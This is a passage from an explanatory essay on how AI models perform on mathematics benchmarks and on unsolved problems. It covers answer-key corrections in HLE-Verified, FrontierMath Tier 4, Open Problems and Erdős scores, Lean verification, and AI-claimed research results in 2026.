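One HLE-Verified correction shows how hard this can be to judge. The question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger target model accepts or rejects them. It asked what acceptance rate to expect in a sanity check that uses the same model in both roles. The original answer was slightly below 1, because graphics processors compute the two passes differently and so produce small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, as the theory requires:

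r = min(1, P_target / P_draft) = 1.

But an engineer running this check on real hardware could well see a rate below 1, and HLE's organizers deliberately included questions based on hands-on experience. The textbook answer is also the one a language model would most likely give. If the question's author meant to ask about real hardware, the correction replaced a hard question with an easy one.

Other corrections are much more reliable. In one mathematics question, the key gave the wrong formula for the dimension of a space of differential forms on n-dimensional projective space. The correct value is n(n + 1)/2, and the team confirmed the error by working out small cases. Anyone with the mathematical background can repeat that check without trusting a model or the team.

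Human review is the main protection, and both projects relied on it. Epoch AI promised that people would thoroughly review everything the AI had flagged. The final count was higher than the first estimate of a third, so the later work evidently did more than remove false alarms. Zhai and colleagues treat the models' answers as supporting evidence, don't accept agreement between models as proof, and leave the final decision to experts. But their published prompts show that models also drafted repairs, chose between candidates and audited the results. An expert who reads a fluent argument for an answer before working on the problem may find it hard to judge that answer independently.

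The HLE-Verified scores show no sign that Alibaba's own model benefited. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 34.3 points on the changed questions, almost exactly the average gain for the seven models, and the order of the models on the full set hardly changed. These results can't rule out a bias toward answers that all strong models give. Every model in the table did better on the repaired questions than on the test as a whole, Grok 4.1 Fast by 14 points, which is consistent with such a bias. But the repairs may simply have made those questions clearer, and the uncertain questions, many of which may still have wrong keys, pull down the overall scores.

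A blind test would help distinguish between these explanations. Specialists who have seen neither the old key nor any model's answer could solve a random sample of the corrected questions, along with some where the models' answers had matched the old key. A few hundred questions would be feasible for HLE, but even 30 problems would be a large project for FrontierMath.

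## From exam answers to unsolved problems

With the corrected answer keys, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, submitting the right answer to 40 of 41 very hard problems. Mathematicians already knew those answers. In research, nobody knows the answer in advance, and a result counts only once someone has proved it. Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) would show expert-level performance on closed questions but wouldn't by itself suggest that a model can do research autonomously. Two sets of unsolved problems that Epoch AI released in 2026 test that ability more directly.

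### A right answer without a proof

Someone who needs the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers can add up the first few, notice that the totals 1, 4, 9 and 16 are squares, and guess 1,000², or 1,000,000. The guess is right, but a grader who sees only the number can't tell whether the solver knows why. Guessing from a pattern can also give a wrong answer. Joining every pair of points on a circle with a line cuts the disc into at most 2 regions for two points, 4 for three, 8 for four and 16 for five. Doubling again would give 32 for six points, but the maximum is 31.

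Mathematicians can notice a pattern long before anyone proves it. As Yang-Hui He recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Gauss saw from tables in the 1790s that there are about x / log x primes up to x, and nobody proved it until 1896.

Yang-Hui He was one of about thirty people who met in Berkeley in May 2025 to write problems for Tier 4. Each problem's answer had to be a single exact number with at least about 20 digits, so Epoch AI didn't need experts to referee proofs, and lucky guesses were almost impossible. But a model can still use unproved shortcuts. It can compute small cases, fit a formula to them, and apply the formula to the case in the question. If the formula is right, the answer will be correct even without a proof. The solutions to Jay Pantone's two Tier 4 problems used numerical shortcuts, each of which would need its own justification in a research paper.

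### Open problems that a program can check

FrontierMath Open Problems consists of research questions that, according to Epoch AI, professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Each one has a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. This works when the solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph or a polynomial. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes four grades of importance. A problem in the lowest grade, "moderately interesting", must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. The typical mathematician would want to know about a result in the highest grade, "breakthrough".

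In March 2026, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the set, and it solved none of the problems. It made some new observations on one problem, but they were of a kind that the problem's author had anticipated and thought relatively uninteresting.

Soon afterwards, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem about hypergraphs, which consist of points and a list of groups of points. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* defines H(n) as the largest possible number of points under two conditions. Every point must belong to some group, and for any selection of groups, at most n points may belong to exactly one of the selected groups. For example, points a, b and c with the groups {a, b} and {a, c} meet these conditions for n = 2. Either group alone contains two points, and if both are selected, only b and c belong to exactly one, because a belongs to both. H(2) is therefore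 at least 3.

Mathematicians already had a lower bound, H(n) ≥ k_n, where

k_1 = 1 and k_n = ⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊(n+1)/2⌋,

and ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. This gives k_2 = 3, k_8 = 20 and k_15 = 43. The task was to write a program that beats the bound by a constant factor, with the improvement in effect by n = 15, where it takes at least 44 points.

A verifier can run such a program for only a finite number of values of n, so passing is strong evidence for the general claim but not a proof. GPT-5.4 Pro also wrote up its argument, and the problem's author, Will Brian, confirmed the solution. He called it exciting, having wondered whether this approach might be possible but found that it seemed hard to work out. He planned to publish the solution, with Barreto and Price as possible coauthors. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* presents the result in a form that a computer can check.

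Brian had estimated that an expert would need one to three months. Epoch AI then gave several other models four attempts each. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded twice and Claude Opus 4.6 once, while GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking always failed. The ability may have been new, although a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all four attempts about 32% of the time. Epoch AI didn't check whether the three other successful models could prove the general result, so it is unclear whether they had more than a working program.

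The set has changed a lot since then. In July, Epoch AI dropped Brian's problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. In March, it had dropped another problem that also had an AI-generated solution. If Epoch AI reconsiders a problem's importance because it has been solved, it will remove problems AI can solve more often than others, and the success rate will look too low. By autumn, according to Yang-Hui He, 10 of the 49 remaining problems had solutions. These were six of the 22 moderately interesting problems, two of the 18 in the next grade, one of the six "major advances" and one of the three "breakthroughs". Counting the two dropped problems would raise the share solved from 20% to 24%.

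AI alone solved five of the ten, and people working with AI solved the other five. This division relies on the solvers' own reports. One problem asked for a polynomial whose symmetries form a group called M23, and one of its solvers said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI first counted that solution as human, then in September introduced a joint label for solutions in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous.

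Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their verifiers might reject correct solutions, and one in September because it was no longer confident that a small enough solution existed. It estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form, so even a perfect mathematician might score only 60%.

### FrontierMath Erdős and proofs in Lean

Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, which this kind of verifier can't check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore requires a formal proof. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogs the questions of Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open questions, all conjectures he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each had to be one whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

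A test works as follows:

1. The model receives the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs.
2. It works without internet access, but with Lean, a computer algebra system and 476,000 mathematics papers from up to 2022. It may try to prove either the conjecture or its negation, and it must stop after 72 hours or $300 of computation.
3. A separate program, Comparator, confirms that the submission proves exactly the official statement and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. Lean's kernel, the core that checks each logical step, then goes through the whole proof again.

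The problems don't need an answer key, so a correct solution can't be marked wrong because of an error in the key. If a conjecture is false, the model can disprove it. However, the Lean statement can still be wrong if it differs from what Erdős meant. Contributors to a Google DeepMind project had already written 50 of the 68 statements, and AI wrote the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that they may contain errors. Unlike FrontierMath's answer keys, the statements are public, so outsiders can check them for errors.

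A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, although Fable 5 had reached about 88% on Tier 4. With so few successes, Astra's true rate could be from about 0.4% to 10%.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. The table lists every problem it solved. Only the solutions to problems 74 and 126 count toward the 3%. Astra also disproved problem 1 in the official run, but that cost $405, which was over the limit.

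| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n positive whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colors if every finite part is almost two-colorable, however strict the "almost"? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
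| 126 | Must the number of primes that divide sums of two different members of a set of n numbers grow faster than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Must a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contain every tree on k points? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, is there a two-colorable network that larger networks can avoid only up to about n^α links? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

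Problem 1 shows why a pattern isn't enough. In the best sets found before, the largest number was about 0.22 × 2^n, which fitted Erdős's belief that it could not fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes. The answer to Problem 74 also went against what its authors had suspected. On a yes-or-no exam, a model could have got both right by guessing.

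Astra's proof for problem 548 is short. Suppose a network has n points and m links. Go through every possible ordering of the points, and each time count the neighbors of the first point. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orderings, and the neighbor counts of all points add up to 2m, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!. An inductive argument, which is the hard part, shows that the total can't exceed (k − 2)n! if some tree on k points is missing. Therefore

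2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, or m ≤ (k − 2)n/2,

and a network with more links than this must contain every such tree. Erdős and Vera Sós had posed the problem in 1962.

More attempts helped only a little. Astra tried 56 of the other 63 problems two to five times each and solved none of them. That was 172 attempts, including the official ones. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 in the official run.

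### Why 3% and 97.6% can both be right

Part of the gap probably comes from Lean, because a model can find a correct argument and run out of money before translating it. An OpenAI model's proof on the unit distance problem, another of Erdős's questions, was 18 pages long, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. Models are getting better at this work. According to Yang-Hui He, Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 14 million lines long, in eleven days. The Erdős test allows only 72 hours.

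The First Proof project offers a comparison that doesn't involve Lean. Its ten problems came from mathematicians' own research and had short, unpublished proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems and thirty experts refereed the 39 written proofs in a double-blind review. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. So models can often write acceptable proofs when a fairly short proof exists. The Erdős problems probably differ mainly in being harder, since specialists had failed to solve most of them for decades.

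Contributors to Tier 4 interpret its scores differently. Ken Ono had reservations about the rigor of GPT-5.2 Pro's solution, whereas Yang-Hui He concluded in a November 2026 account that AI can solve a generic, well-defined research problem 90% of the time. That conclusion is too strong, because the Tier 4 score is evidence about problems that a specialist has already solved and can turn into a calculation. Bloom's 68 problems are also well defined, and Astra solved 3% of them. Those problems are unusually hard, so they don't give a typical rate either. First Proof's ten problems are probably closer to a mathematician's ordinary work.

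None of these tests measures how well AI chooses questions. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, says that finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Zheng and colleagues also list searching the literature, doing calculations and refining the question itself as parts of research. Even Yang-Hui He says that no major conjecture from AI has yet passed the test he and his colleagues proposed. To pass, AI must produce the conjecture without human help, and mathematicians must find it clear and worth working on.

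### Results outside the benchmarks

The strongest evidence that high scores carry over to research comes from solutions to unsolved problems that AI companies and mathematicians announced in 2026. Some have been checked more thoroughly than others. The table is based on Yang-Hui He, Adamczewski and Bloom, and Epoch AI, except for the October entry.

| 2026 | Claim | System | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
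| May | Counterexample to the unit distance conjecture | OpenAI model | Proof in Lean; a mathematician has since improved the argument |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | Claude Fable 5 | Explicit formulas, which anyone can check by calculation |
| August | The six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure | Internal Claude model | About 120 pages; Claude also wrote a Lean proof |
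| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | Internal OpenAI model | Proof in Lean; review by a committee will take over a year |
| October | Results on 372 open problems | Same OpenAI model | Lean proofs for 127 |

The September and October claims come from the same unreleased model, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claims results on about 9% of them, or 3% counting only those with Lean proofs. OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, all three from the group without Lean proofs. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that claims of a single agent solving problems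 on the first attempt remain unverified until others can use the model and replicate them. A Lean proof can establish that a theorem is true, but not how much help or computation the model had.

Bloom fixed his list in August, which makes it harder to pick out only the successes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release. That is a quarter of the list in about two months, compared with Astra's two problems. The count isn't a benchmark score, because OpenAI's model didn't work under the $300 limit and it includes any solutions that people found. For models trained on more recent text, Epoch AI can exclude problems whose solutions the models could have read, leaving 51 if it excludes all 17.

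Mathematicians also appear to be using AI in their research. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% by August, according to Epoch AI. But only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

Some mathematicians object to using open problems as tests at all. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medalists warned in an open letter that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter, according to Hindustan Times. Bloom has written informal explanations of Astra's five proofs, but considers these explanations placeholders until experts fully understand the arguments.
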